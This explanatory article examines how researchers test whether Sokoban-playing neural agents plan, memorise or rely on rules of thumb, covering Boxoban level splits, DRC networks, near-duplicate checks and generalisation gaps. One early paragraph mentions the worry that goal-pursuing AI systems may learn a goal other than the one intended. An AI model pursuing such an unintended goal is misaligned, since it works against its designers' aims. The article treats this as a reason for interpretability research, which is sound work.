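# Telling whether a learned agent plans or memorises: tests on unseen puzzle levels

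## Planning, memorising and learned rules of thumb in puzzle-playing agents

A neural network trained on thousands of puzzles can often solve new ones, but this doesn't show how it solves them. It may work out a sequence of moves before making them, recall what worked on earlier puzzles, or apply rules of thumb that happen to carry over. Researchers have studied this question mainly in Sokoban, a Japanese computer game from the early 1980s in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. Most of this work uses agents (programs that observe a situation and act in it) that learned the game by trial and error.

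Whether an agent plans or memorises also matters outside games. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) connect the question to a worry that AI systems that pursue goals through internal reasoning might learn in training a different goal from the one their designers intended. Checking for that requires knowing whether a network represents future actions at all, which is easier to find out in a small puzzle agent than in a large commercial model.

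### Sokoban and one small level

A level is a fixed layout of walls, boxes, targets and a player on a grid, with as many targets as boxes. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player cannot pull boxes. Any box can go on any target, and the level ends in success when every target holds a box.

In the level below, `#` marks a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box and `.` a target.

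```
########
#  #####
#  #####
#@$. $.#
#  #####
########
```

The player stands in a room two squares wide, with a corridor leading to the right. One box sits in front of the corridor's entrance, where there is a target. The other box sits inside the corridor, one push short of the target at the far end.

One step to the right pushes the near box onto its target but makes the level unsolvable, because the box then blocks the corridor. The player can only push it further in, until it hits the far box and stops, and cannot get around it to move it back. The player can therefore never give the far box the one push it needs.

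Pushing the near box down is just as bad, because the box lands in the bottom corner of the room, with walls below it and to its right. The player can solve the level by first walking beneath the box and pushing it up one square (a second push would put it in the top corner). The player then enters the corridor, pushes the far box home, comes back, pushes the near box down to where it began and pushes it right onto its target. The solution takes seventeen moves, four of them pushes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of test levels on this pattern because a player who takes the nearest target first always fails them.

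Players use the word "deadlock" for a position from which no sequence of moves can solve the level. *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) defines the idea precisely as an "unrecoverable configuration", a set of boxes placed so that no sequence of moves can bring them all to targets. If any subset of the boxes is in such a configuration, the level cannot be solved. The simplest case is a box in a corner off target, and another is two boxes side by side against a wall. The plugged corridor is harder to spot because one of its two boxes is already on a target and the other would be free to move if the player could reach it.

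In the same report, Culberson proved that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and a problem in the class is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it. For the proof, Culberson built levels that behave like a computer with a finite tape, so that each level has a solution exactly when the computer halts and accepts its input. The levels are made of one-way passages, resettable gates and crossings, most of which work by deadlock. For example, a player who goes the wrong way through a passage leaves a box where it cannot be recovered.

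No quickly computed rule can therefore give the right answer on every level of every size, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. But the theorem concerns levels that grow without limit, and the levels in most experiments are small. On an open 8×8 floor, four boxes and a player can be arranged in about 38 million ways, which an ordinary computer can search through. Worst-case hardness so does not show that a network must plan to do well on typical small levels.

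### Generated levels and training by reward

Researchers produce levels in bulk by procedural generation, in which a program places walls, boxes, targets and the player partly at random, under constraints that keep the level playable. The central set for this subject comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). Each level has 10×10 squares and four boxes, and the outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 interior. The team removed repeats by hashing, which gives each level a short fingerprint for comparison, and released the levels publicly as Boxoban, with some set aside for testing. There are so many possible levels that, the team argued, an agent could not rely on a stored table matching pictures to moves.

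Their agents learned from reward alone. At each step the agent receives a picture of the level and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the reward still to come. The game then returns a numerical reward. Guez and colleagues gave 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and −0.01 for every step, and they stopped each attempt after 120 steps. In the small level above, the tempting first push earns a point but leads to no more, so an agent that makes it and then uses up all 120 steps ends with about −0.2. The seventeen-move solution earns about 11.8. Training discounts later rewards by 3% per step, which reduces the final 10 points to about 6.1 as seen from the first move, still several times the reward for the greedy push.

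The learning rule adjusts the network's parameters in proportion to

(gₜ − vₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the move the agent made at step t, hₜ is everything it had observed up to then, π is the probability it gave that move, vₜ is the reward it predicted and gₜ is an estimate of the reward that followed, based on what happened. (The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that raises the expression after it most steeply.) When a move turns out better than predicted, the rule makes it more likely in similar circumstances; when it turns out worse, less likely. The rule contains no example solutions and no reference to how the network arrived at its move. Anything inside the network that raises the score gets strengthened.

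Agents of this kind are model-free, meaning they have no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. By contrast, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns a model of its game and runs a tree search over that model before each move, so anyone who reads its code can see that it looks ahead. The code of a model-free agent doesn't show whether it plans, so evidence has to come from its behaviour or internal activity.

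### Three explanations of success

If a trained agent solves the corridor level, one explanation is memorisation. Its success would then depend on having seen this level, or a near copy of it, in training, and on its network having in effect stored the answer.

Another is a learned heuristic, a general rule of thumb for choosing a good move from the current position without looking ahead. An example is "Keep a box out of a corridor's mouth while another box inside still needs a push." An agent that had learned this rule would avoid the trap here, and in corridors it had never seen, without representing what would happen if it pushed right. A network with a million or more parameters has room for many such rules, some of them too intricate to put into words.

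The remaining explanation is that the agent plans, choosing its move by forming possible sequences of future actions and judging their consequences. In the corridor level, it might look far enough ahead along the push to the right to detect the blocked corridor, reject that push, and consider the push upwards instead.

Much of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence comes from treating planning and memorisation as the only two options. If an agent solves levels it cannot have met, it has not memorised them whole, but it may be using learned rules of thumb, which also carry over to new levels. Showing that it plans therefore requires separate evidence that it is not relying on such rules. Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that plans may still lose a level if its plans are too short or it misjudges where they lead.

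An agent can also combine planning, memorisation and rules of thumb. It might follow a rule that keeps boxes out of corners, plan the order in which to place them, and recall a familiar cluster of walls from training. For a real network, it often makes sense to ask how much each contributes to its success, and on which levels.

### What counts as planning

Many definitions in reinforcement learning say that an agent plans when it simulates possible futures with a model of its environment and chooses its actions based on the results. Read strictly, these definitions exclude model-free agents regardless of how they behave. Guez and colleagues objected that such definitions emphasise explicit look-ahead over the foresight it produces. They proposed measuring planning by behaviour instead, using three properties that a planner should show.

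An agent that plans should generalise relatively easily to new situations. A network that only predicts the value of positions has to be accurate across an enormous number of them, whereas a planner can work out what it needs from the current position. A planner should also learn from relatively little data, since the rules of a game are presumably easier to learn than the value of every position they allow. Finally, it should benefit from extra time to think, especially when a wrong move cannot be undone.

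Anyone can test for these marks of planning without examining the network's internals, but each could have another cause. Good heuristics also generalise. A network whose structure suits grid puzzles may learn from few levels for that reason alone. Extra time might help a network with a memory because information needs several rounds of computation to travel across the board. The three marks together are stronger evidence than any one alone, provided that no single rival explanation accounts for all of them.

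Bush and colleagues questioned the behavioural evidence, asking whether the apparent planning might come from "complex learned heuristics". They characterise planning by what happens inside the agent, and define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It can make these predictions in any way, so it does not need an explicit model of its environment. They note that this is close to the usage in classical AI, where planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and in neuroscience, where it means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. The characterisation covers only planning at the moment of decision, so an agent that rehearsed with a simulator during training and now acts on the habits it formed there does not plan in this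 sense.

The requirement that a plan influence behaviour rules out a network whose record of its coming moves has no effect on what it does. The requirement that the agent evaluate its plan matters more for distinguishing planning from memorising. An agent replaying a stored solution also carries a sequence of future actions that drives its behaviour, but it does not check where those actions lead. Evaluation is the hardest condition to establish, because a plan that improves over time may have been tested for its consequences or may just have been unfinished.

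Taufeeque and colleagues also distinguish having a plan from searching. They define a plan as the sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model, usually called a probe, can read the plan off the network. Given the network's current internal state zₜ and a possible future situation sₖ, the probe m returns the action that the agent will take there, aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ), with good average accuracy. Second, altering zₜ changes the agent's later actions in the way that the probe then predicts. Search further requires a process that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates the predicted outcome of each and selects the one with the highest value.

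The claims "the agent has a plan", "the agent plans" and "the agent searches" go from weakest to strongest, and evidence for one does not establish a stronger one. A network could form a single route, detect that a wall blocks it and repair the blocked part. This would arguably meet Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning, but it would not be search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, because the network never compared competing plans. Writers who use "planning" for all three can appear to disagree about a network when they only mean different things by the word.

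### Imitating a planner in one pass

Guez and colleagues describe a case that is difficult for every definition of planning: a deep network trained on examples until it reproduces a planning program's output almost perfectly. It is unclear whether a definition should exclude such a network. Researchers call this amortised planning because the designers run the look-ahead once, when preparing the training data, and the network then returns answers of similar quality in a single pass.

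In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to play chess without generating sequences of future moves. They took the positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that does search through future moves, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained the transformers on the resulting 15 billion or so estimates to predict the chance of winning from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the predictor once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest score.

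The largest version of the model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human players at fast chess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles in which the whole sequence of moves had to be right. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain the score. Stockfish, which the model was trained to imitate, solved 99.8% of the puzzles and remained clearly the stronger player.

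The program's behaviour gives mixed evidence of planning. It generalises very well, but it needed a vast amount of data, and it cannot use extra time because it makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Under the conditions of Bush and colleagues, whether it plans depends on its internal computation. If the network goes from position to score without representing any continuation, it is a learned heuristic, however well it plays, and the planning took place in Stockfish. However, the single pass could include some look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues point out that transformers may learn to carry out an iterative computation across their layers, and in their experiments extra depth helped up to about sixteen layers.

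The program's play in overwhelmingly won positions shows what can go wrong without a plan. It sometimes started on one way to force checkmate and then switched to another, and could fail to win as a result. The training data scored every forced mate the same, at 100%, and the network had no record of its own earlier moves, so nothing kept it to the line it had started. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by consulting Stockfish in such positions.

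The chess network learned by copying a planner, while the Sokoban agents learned only from rewards. But reward training could in principle also produce a large set of judgements about positions that lets an agent choose good moves without looking ahead. Sokoban results are not firm evidence of planning unless they account for this possibility.

### The DRC network

Most of the Sokoban evidence comes from one network design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Guez and colleagues wanted it to be flexible, with no built-in planning procedure.

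An encoder first turns the picture of the level into a grid of numbers. It consists of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every place in the image. In Sokoban the grid has 10×10 positions, one for each square of the level, with 32 numbers at each.

The encoded picture then enters a stack of D memory modules. Each is a ConvLSTM, a variant of the LSTM, which is a standard network for sequences. An LSTM stores numbers in a cell state and uses learned gates to control how much old content it keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it passes on. In a ConvLSTM, the cell state has the same layout as the board, and a 3×3 filter computes the updates, so each square's update depends on that square and its immediate neighbours. Every module receives the encoded picture, its own previous state and the output of the module below. The bottom module instead receives the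 top module's output from the previous round. Each module also receives the average and maximum of its own last output over the whole board, which lets information travel long distances quickly.

The network runs through the entire stack N times before each move. If f stands for one pass through the stack, iₜ for the encoded picture and sₜ₋₁ for the memory left over from the previous move, then with N = 3 the new memory is

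sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

Each module in the stack has its own parameters, which it reuses on every pass, known as a tick. The memory carries over from move to move, so the agent can continue an unfinished computation after it moves.

After the last tick, the network combines the top module's output with the encoded picture and passes them through a fully connected layer. A policy head uses the result to compute the probability of each move, and a value head uses it to estimate future reward.

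In DRC(D, N), D is the number of modules and N is the number of ticks per move. DRC(3,3) therefore makes nine module updates in sequence for every move, while DRC(1,1) makes one and is a plain ConvLSTM. In the versions that Guez and colleagues trained, the larger network has about 2.04 million parameters against 1.75 million and does about three times as much computation. The two networks therefore differ largely in how much they compute before each move, although the extra parameters confound the comparison somewhat. Leaving aside the whole-board summary, a filter of this size carries information one square per update, so within a single move information can cross the floor of a Boxoban level in DRC(3,3) but reach only the next square in DRC(1,1).

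The design lets the agent calculate routes step by step but does not require it to. Its memory is laid out like the board and updated from neighbouring squares, which suits a game in which everything happens between neighbouring squares. This would help an agent that relied on local rules of thumb as readily as one that planned.

DRC(3,3) is also a design that different groups have trained separately. Bush and colleagues trained a network on a symbolic version of the game with an 8×8 grid, in which the agent receives the contents of each square instead of an image. Taufeeque and colleagues trained another, with 1.29 million parameters, on images in which each square is a single pixel. Agreement between these networks is stronger evidence than repeated tests on one of them, and a difference between them may come from the training rather than the design.

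## Testing on levels the agent has never seen

The most common test for memorisation is to try an agent on levels kept out of its training. An agent that had only stored solutions would do well on its training levels and badly on these. If an agent does well on both, the result counts against memorisation, provided that the held-out levels are new to it, which takes some care to check.

### How researchers make a held-out set

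Testing starts with a program that generates levels, all of which should be solvable. An unsolvable level lowers every agent's score and gives no information about any of them. The program can begin with the boxes on their targets and pull them away, so that the same moves in reverse solve the level. It can also place everything freely, then run a solver to check that a solution exists.

In *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion*, Baghal (2026) used a solver to check levels made by a neural network that fills in a blank board square by square. The solver searches over pushes rather than single steps, treats all the squares the player can walk to as one position, and ignores pushes onto squares from which no box could ever reach a target. Of 50,000 generated levels, 77.4% had a solution. Removing one interior wall made 94.5% of the rest solvable, so changing a single square can determine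 whether a level has a solution.

Duplicates are the next problem, because two copies of a level could end up on opposite sides of the split. They are common when a generator works from a few templates. *PuzzleClone* (2025) describes a program that made 1,000 variants of each of 86 logic puzzles. Removing variants with the same underlying logic, regardless of names and item order, left 83,657 of the original 86,000. The hashing that Guez and colleagues used for Boxoban is less thorough, because it catches duplicates only if they match in all 100 squares.

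The researcher then divides the levels. Boxoban has an unfiltered part, which comes straight from the generator, and medium and hard parts, made up of levels that earlier agents failed to solve. The unfiltered part has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 held-out levels, and the medium part has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 held-out levels. In both parts, the training and held-out sets have no levels in common. The hard part is a single set of 3,332 levels.

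Researchers often train on one part and test on another, so overlaps between the parts matter too. Guez and colleagues kept the overlap small by generating new medium levels instead of picking them from the unfiltered ones. The unfiltered training levels share 119 levels with the medium training levels and 10 with the medium held-out levels. The published counts differ for the overlap between the unfiltered held-out levels and the medium training levels, with 10 in one place and 1 in another, but either number is far too small to affect a score.

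The term "test set" refers to different levels in different sources. Guez and colleagues (2019) use it for the 100,000 unfiltered held-out levels. In *boxoban levels*, the notes published with the data, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) call those levels a validation set and list a further 1,000 as the test set. Taufeeque and colleagues used the 1,000 levels to make their results comparable with the 2019 ones, which suggests that the 2019 scores were measured on the smaller set.

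During training, the agent plays only the training levels, but it can play each one many times. Training in the 2019 experiments usually lasted a billion steps. Each attempt takes up to 120 steps, so the agent makes at least 8.3 million attempts. With 900,000 training levels, this is nine or more attempts per level on average, which gives the agent some opportunity to memorise. For the test, the researcher stops all learning, runs the agent on the held-out levels and counts how many it finishes within the time limit.

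If researchers compare fifty versions of an agent on the same held-out levels and report the best, they have partly chosen it for its luck on those levels. They can avoid this by choosing the version on a separate validation set and using the test set only at the end. For *What must be built in?* (2026), a study of small networks learning Sudoku, the researchers also recorded a hash of their split before any training in the main study and left out every puzzle they had used for evaluation in an earlier exploratory study.

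### Near-copies that a hash does not catch

A Sokoban board can be rotated and reflected in eight ways, counting the original. Rotating a level by 90 degrees changes its hash, but the old solution still works if each move is rotated too. The hash also changes if the player starts one square further left or if a wall in an unused corner is removed. A test set can therefore pass an exact-match check and still contain levels that the agent has effectively already seen.

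Some Sudoku researchers apply a stricter standard. In the dataset described in *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026), no test puzzle can be turned into any of the 3.83 million training puzzles by relabelling digits, swapping blocks of rows or columns, or flipping the grid along its diagonal. A similar check for Sokoban would be easy to write. The program would generate all eight rotations and reflections of a level, move the player in each to a standard square within its reach (say, the first in reading order), and hash the version that comes first alphabetically.

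However, rotated copies may help a memorising agent less than one would expect. Rotation changes both the network's input and the moves it has to make, so a stored answer is useless unless the network has also learned how rotation changes it. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports, for example, that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network for puzzles, processes a relabelled Sudoku as an entirely new input, even though its training included such transformations. When the researchers also gave the network nine relabelled copies of each puzzle, its accuracy rose by 18.2%. The copies would have made no difference if the network had handled all versions alike.

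Small edits are the more serious risk, since both the picture and the answer may stay almost the same. Baghal measured how common they are. The aim was to find out whether the level-generating network copied its training data, but the comparison required the same measurement for real held-out levels. For each of 50,000 held-out Boxoban levels, Baghal found the most similar of 450,000 training levels and counted the squares on which the two differed. The count ignored where the player stood, since a player can usually walk from one starting square to the other without changing anything. (This doesn't hold if boxes or walls separate the two squares.)

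The median held-out level differed from its closest training level in 12 of 100 squares. Nineteen held-out levels matched a training level exactly, and 7.5% were within five squares of one. Baghal names the dataset only as Boxoban, but the sizes match only its medium part. The figures may differ somewhat for the unfiltered part, which has twice as many training levels and so gives each held-out level more chances of a close match.

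Two levels at a distance of 12 differ in nearly a fifth of the 64 squares inside the outer wall, where all the differences fall. Moving one box from one floor square to another changes two squares. A level that differs from its nearest neighbour in five squares might therefore have two boxes in new places and one wall added or removed, which is often enough to require a different solution.

The agents cannot have reached their high scores just by recalling answers to whole levels, even if near-copies of training levels are counted. The 19 exact matches are 0.04% of the held-out levels. If the generator favours no orientation, counting the seven other rotations and reflections of each level should add about 130 matches, for a total of 0.3%. Even an agent that recalled an answer for every held-out level that differs from a training level by at most five squares would solve only 7.5% by recall.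 The best agents of Guez and colleagues solved 95% of held-out medium levels.

However, the held-out levels consist of the same corners, corridors and dead ends as the training levels, in similar proportions but new arrangements. Baghal also cut each board into 64 overlapping windows of 3×3 squares and compared how often each pattern occurred in the held-out and training levels. The difference shrank steadily as the sample grew, and Baghal attributes it mainly to small samples covering few patterns. A learned rule about how to treat a box in a particular kind of corner will therefore apply just as well to the held-out levels.

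### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of how much an agent depends on familiar levels is the generalisation gap:

gap = share of training levels solved − share of held-out levels solved.

An agent that solves 98% of its training levels and 90% of the held-out ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. If both sets are equally difficult, about 8 in every 100 training levels are ones that the agent solves only because it has practised on them. (A footnote by Guez and colleagues describes the subtraction the other way round, but their chart uses the order given here.)

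A small gap does not mean the agent is good, since an agent that solves half the levels in each set has no gap. It also does not rule out memorisation if the split is poor. For example, 4×4 Sudoku, the smallest kind, has only 288 complete grids, and each gives rise to many puzzles, depending on which digits are left in. As *What must be built in?* points out, splitting the puzzles at random leaves every complete grid represented in training. A network could then do equally well on both sets by memorising the 288 grids, working out which one fits the digits shown and filling in the rest.

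To deal with this, the researchers held out 58 of the 288 grids, along with every puzzle made from them. They also built a second test set, matched in difficulty, of new puzzles whose complete grids had appeared in training. A network that does better on the second set is relying on grids it has seen. This comparison is more informative than the ordinary gap because it separates having seen the puzzle from having seen the solution. A Sokoban version might compare new levels whose wall layouts appeared in training with new levels whose layouts did not.

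### How many test levels are enough

A score on a sample of levels is an estimate of how the agent would do on all the levels that the generator could produce. If the agent solves a share p of n independently drawn levels, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the agent solves 990 of 1,000 unseen levels. Then the solve rate p is 0.99 and its standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01/1,000), or about 0.0031. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about ±0.6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 98.4% and 99.6%. With 100,000 levels, the margin would be a tenth as large.

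This accounts only for chance in the choice of test levels. Training also involves chance, so two agents with the same design can turn out differently. For this reason, Guez and colleagues averaged most of their results over five separately trained networks.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, used a much smaller test. They trained language models on several tasks, including Sokoban. In their method, the model attempts a task, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. The model then learns to produce the successful second attempt without the reflection. They used 10,000 Sokoban levels for training and 100 for testing. Each level had one box, no walls except the border and a solution of at most eight moves, whereas half the unfiltered training levels in Boxoban take 30 moves or more.

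One of the models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved 87% of the test levels after this training and 6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With 100 levels, the margin of error on the higher score is about ±7 points, much smaller than the 81-point difference. Another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, scored 20% with the full method and 24% when it could not reuse reflections from earlier levels. Shi and colleagues suggest that stored reflections may have spread early mistakes. But this 4-point difference is within the margin of error, even if the four attempts sampled per level all count as independent tests.

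A bigger problem is how new the 100 levels were. Shi and colleagues kept the training and test levels "disjoint at the layout level", meaning that no complete layout occurs in both. But in a room without inner walls, a layout is just the positions of the box, the target and the player. Grids of 6×6 to 8×8, including the border, allow 60,000 layouts in total. About half have no solution, because a box in a corner cannot move and a box against a wall can only slide along it.

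If we ignore the player's position, as Baghal's comparison does, only 988 solvable combinations of box and target positions remain, and fewer with the limit of eight moves. The 10,000 training levels cover these about ten times over. Almost every test level must therefore have the same box and target positions as some training level and differ only in where the player starts. A model could in principle do well by storing fewer than a thousand short push routes and a rule for walking to the box.

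This doesn't show that the models did so, and the one that scored 6% gained little from 10,000 familiar levels. Shi and colleagues wanted to compare two training methods, and the test is adequate for that. But they also describe Sokoban as requiring long-horizon planning, and a score on these levels is very weak evidence of such planning.

### Seven networks on the same levels

The 2019 experiments used a much stronger test. Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the unfiltered Boxoban levels, with a billion steps of practice each, and tested them on held-out levels. (How they compared earlier in training, or with fewer levels, is a separate matter.)

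| Network | Built-in planning procedure | Held-out levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 99% |
| ResNet | none | 96% |
| Plain CNN | none | 92% |
| I2A | simulates 15 moves ahead with a learned model | 84% |
| LSTM | none | 74% |
| ATreeC | builds a tree of predicted positions, two or three moves deep | 57% |
| VIN | repeats a route-finding calculation across the map | 56% |

The plain CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a stack of about nine convolutional layers. The ResNet is a deeper convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. Both are feed-forward networks, meaning that information passes through the layers once for each move and the network keeps no memory of earlier moves. The LSTM in the table has a memory, but stores it as a list of numbers that doesn't preserve the layout of the board.

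The other three networks have a structure modelled on planning. I2A, the imagination-augmented agent, learns to predict the next picture and reward, repeats this to simulate several steps ahead, and uses the results when choosing a move. ATreeC predicts the outcome of each possible move, and of each move after that, then uses the estimated values of those outcomes to evaluate the current moves. VIN, the value iteration network, imitates a standard method for finding routes, in which value spreads outwards from the goal one square at a time.

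Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and ResNet, and the scores agree well. After a billion steps, the DRC(3,3) solved 99.2% of the 1,000 test levels and the ResNet 95.4%. Another billion steps raised these scores to 99.3% and 97.9%. The I2A score is less certain. Guez and colleagues give 84% in their main comparison and 88% in an appendix, while the agent's inventors reported 90% in 2017. The inventors trained it on an endless supply of newly generated levels, so it had nothing to memorise. Guez and colleagues suggest that their fixed training set caused some overfitting, and note that their I2A also had to learn its model of the game from scratch while learning to play.

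These results almost rule out memorising whole levels as an explanation for the best scores. An agent that solves 99% of the held-out levels must have learned something general about Sokoban, because very little of its success can come from having seen those levels before.

Held-out scores are much weaker evidence of planning. The plain CNN, which has no planning procedure and no memory, solved more levels than any of the three networks built to plan. If the held-out score measured planning, the CNN would have to be a better planner than I2A, which contains a simulator of the game. A simpler explanation is that a network well suited to pictures can solve the great majority of these levels by applying good rules of thumb to the picture.

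The specialised networks may have scored poorly because their kind of planning does not suit Sokoban, so their scores do not show that planning is useless there. ATreeC looks only two or three moves ahead, but a level typically takes about thirty. VIN's calculation suits a fixed map, but every push in Sokoban changes the map. On a task that involved only finding a way through a 32×32 grid of obstacles, VIN reached 97% and a plain CNN 90%. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain VIN's Sokoban score, since Guez and colleagues tried 102 combinations of settings and averaged the five best runs.

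Size might also play a part, but some of the published parameter counts are wrong. The counts were about 63,000 for VIN, 2.1 million for the CNN, 7.8 million for I2A and 52.6 million for the ResNet. Taufeeque and colleagues built a ResNet from the 2019 description and counted only 3.07 million. The original team confirmed to them that the networks were of comparable size and that some of the published counts were typographical errors. VIN was probably much smaller than the rest, but size does not explain why I2A did worse than the CNN.

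A good reply to the argument from the CNN's score is that a feed-forward network's layers might work through a plan one after another, as those of the chess transformers might. Such a network has no built-in planning procedure, but neither does the DRC. Guez and colleagues accept that deep feed-forward networks could in principle do this within a single move. The plain CNN has about as many layers as DRC(3,3) has rounds of computation per move, and the ResNet has about three times as many layers. Taufeeque and colleagues later reported signs of a plan inside a ResNet of this design. A feed-forward network's main handicap would be having to start its plan afresh after every move, because it cannot carry over an unfinished calculation.

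If this is right, the CNN's 92% might come partly from planning, so its score cannot measure what heuristics alone achieve. The reply is less convincing for another network, a DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues trained as a tool for selecting harder levels. They erased its memory before every move. With a single round of updates per move, it had very little room to work through a sequence of thirty moves, or even ten, but it still solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels.

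Most unfiltered levels, then, seem to require little or no looking ahead beyond what a few layers can do. Any advantage from planning has to show in the remaining 5% or so, and strong agents are hard to tell apart there because they all score close to the maximum. Taufeeque and colleagues' two networks differ by 1.4 points on the unfiltered test levels. But on medium levels that neither had trained on, DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% and the ResNet 59.4%.

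## Varying how many levels and how much practice the agent gets

Strong agents differ far more in how much training they need than in their final scores on unfiltered Sokoban levels. Guez and colleagues counted learning from relatively little data as one of three signs that an agent plans.

### Level efficiency and step efficiency

"Little data" can mean few levels or little practice. Level efficiency is how few distinct training levels an agent needs to do well on held-out ones. Step efficiency is how few game steps it needs to reach a given success rate, however many levels those steps cover. Researchers often call both "sample efficiency", but an agent can have one without the other. An agent that replays the same 1,000 levels for a billion steps and then solves new ones is level-efficient but not step-efficient. An agent that gets a fresh level at every attempt and solves most new levels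 after 20 million steps is step-efficient, but it might have learned little if limited to 1,000 levels.

Sample efficiency and generalisation need separate experiments. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games with generated levels, and a protocol for each measure. To measure sample efficiency, which in this paper means step efficiency, researchers train and test the agent on the full range of levels. To measure generalisation, they train it on a fixed set, normally 500 levels, and test it on the full range. *Impoola* (2025), which deals with agents that learn from images, keeps this division but uses fixed sets of 200 easy or 1,000 hard levels.

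### What each explanation predicts

An agent that only stored answers would need very many training levels to solve new ones, because each answer works only for one level and its near-copies. In Baghal's comparison, 7.5% of held-out Boxoban levels were within five squares of one of the 450,000 training levels. If near-copies are evenly spread, that share would fall to about 0.2% with 10,000 training levels and about 0.02% with 1,000. An agent that still solves a good share of new levels after training on so few has learned something general.

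A planner needs to know the rules of the game. A few hundred levels might be enough to learn them, because the rules are the same on every level and a single attempt gives many examples of how boxes move. But most planners cannot follow every line of play to its end, so they must also learn to judge unfinished positions, which may take many more levels.

It is harder to predict how many levels an agent needs if it learns rules of thumb. It could learn "keep boxes out of corners" from a handful of levels, but an intricate rule about walls, boxes and targets takes many, because the network has to separate the features that matter from those that appear by chance in its training levels. Good performance on unseen levels after training on only a few is therefore good evidence against memorisation and some evidence against a large stock of intricate rules, but it does little to exclude simple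 rules that suit the game.

### Fewer levels in Sokoban and Boxworld

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on sets of 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 levels, all from the unfiltered training set, and tested them on the same held-out levels. With fewer levels, the agent practises each one more often. Training usually lasts a billion steps, which is enough for at least 830 attempts at each of 10,000 levels, or at least 8,300 at each of 1,000.

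The larger network, DRC(3,3), did better on held-out levels than DRC(1,1) at every training-set size and also had the smaller generalisation gap. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). If the training and held-out levels are equally difficult, DRC(3,3) solved about 650 of the 10,000 training levels only because it had practised on them, and DRC(1,1) about 3,350.

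DRC(3,3) has only 17% more parameters, but it does about three times as much computation before each move. From size alone, one might expect the opposite result, since a network with more parameters has more room to store answers.

The parameter counts suggest why that might help. The two extra memory modules in DRC(3,3) add about 290,000 parameters, or 145,000 each, so DRC(1,1) has about 1.6 million parameters outside its single module. Nearly all of these are in the fully connected layer near the end, which both networks have. This layer has separate parameters for every square, so what it learns about a box in one place does not carry over to another, which makes it well suited to storing particular layouts. The memory modules apply the same filters everywhere, and DRC(3,3) can do more of its computation in them. That computation could be a plan spreading across the board or a set of local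 rules with a longer reach.

Guez and colleagues repeated the experiment in Boxworld, a game on a 14×14 grid in which the player collects coloured keys and uses them to open boxes of the same colour. Many boxes contain another key, and the player can see which key each box contains. One sequence of boxes leads to the goal, while others lead to dead ends. Each key works only once, so using one on the wrong box can make the level unsolvable. In their version, the right sequence had at most four steps and the wrong branches were three boxes long.

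They trained the same two networks on about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 Boxworld levels. The results closely resembled those in Sokoban, and the larger network again overfitted less. The advantage of DRC(3,3) is therefore not limited to box-pushing games. But because the networks were the same in both games, the Boxworld results don't show whether that advantage comes from planning or from the architecture.

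### How much an agent can memorise

These gaps are easier to interpret if we know how many levels an agent can memorise when it has no alternative. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in small mazes with objects that give positive or negative rewards. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1.

In the ordinary version, each kind of object is always good or always bad, so an agent can learn a general rule. In the random version, a coin flip decides whether to reverse the reward of each object in each training maze, and the result stays the same whenever that maze comes up again. No rule predicts which objects are good, so to score well an agent has to recognise the maze and recall what it found there before. The table shows average scores for the three best agents with convolutional networks in the simplest type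 of maze.

| Training levels | Ordinary rewards: training levels | Ordinary rewards: new levels | Random rewards: training levels | Random rewards: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

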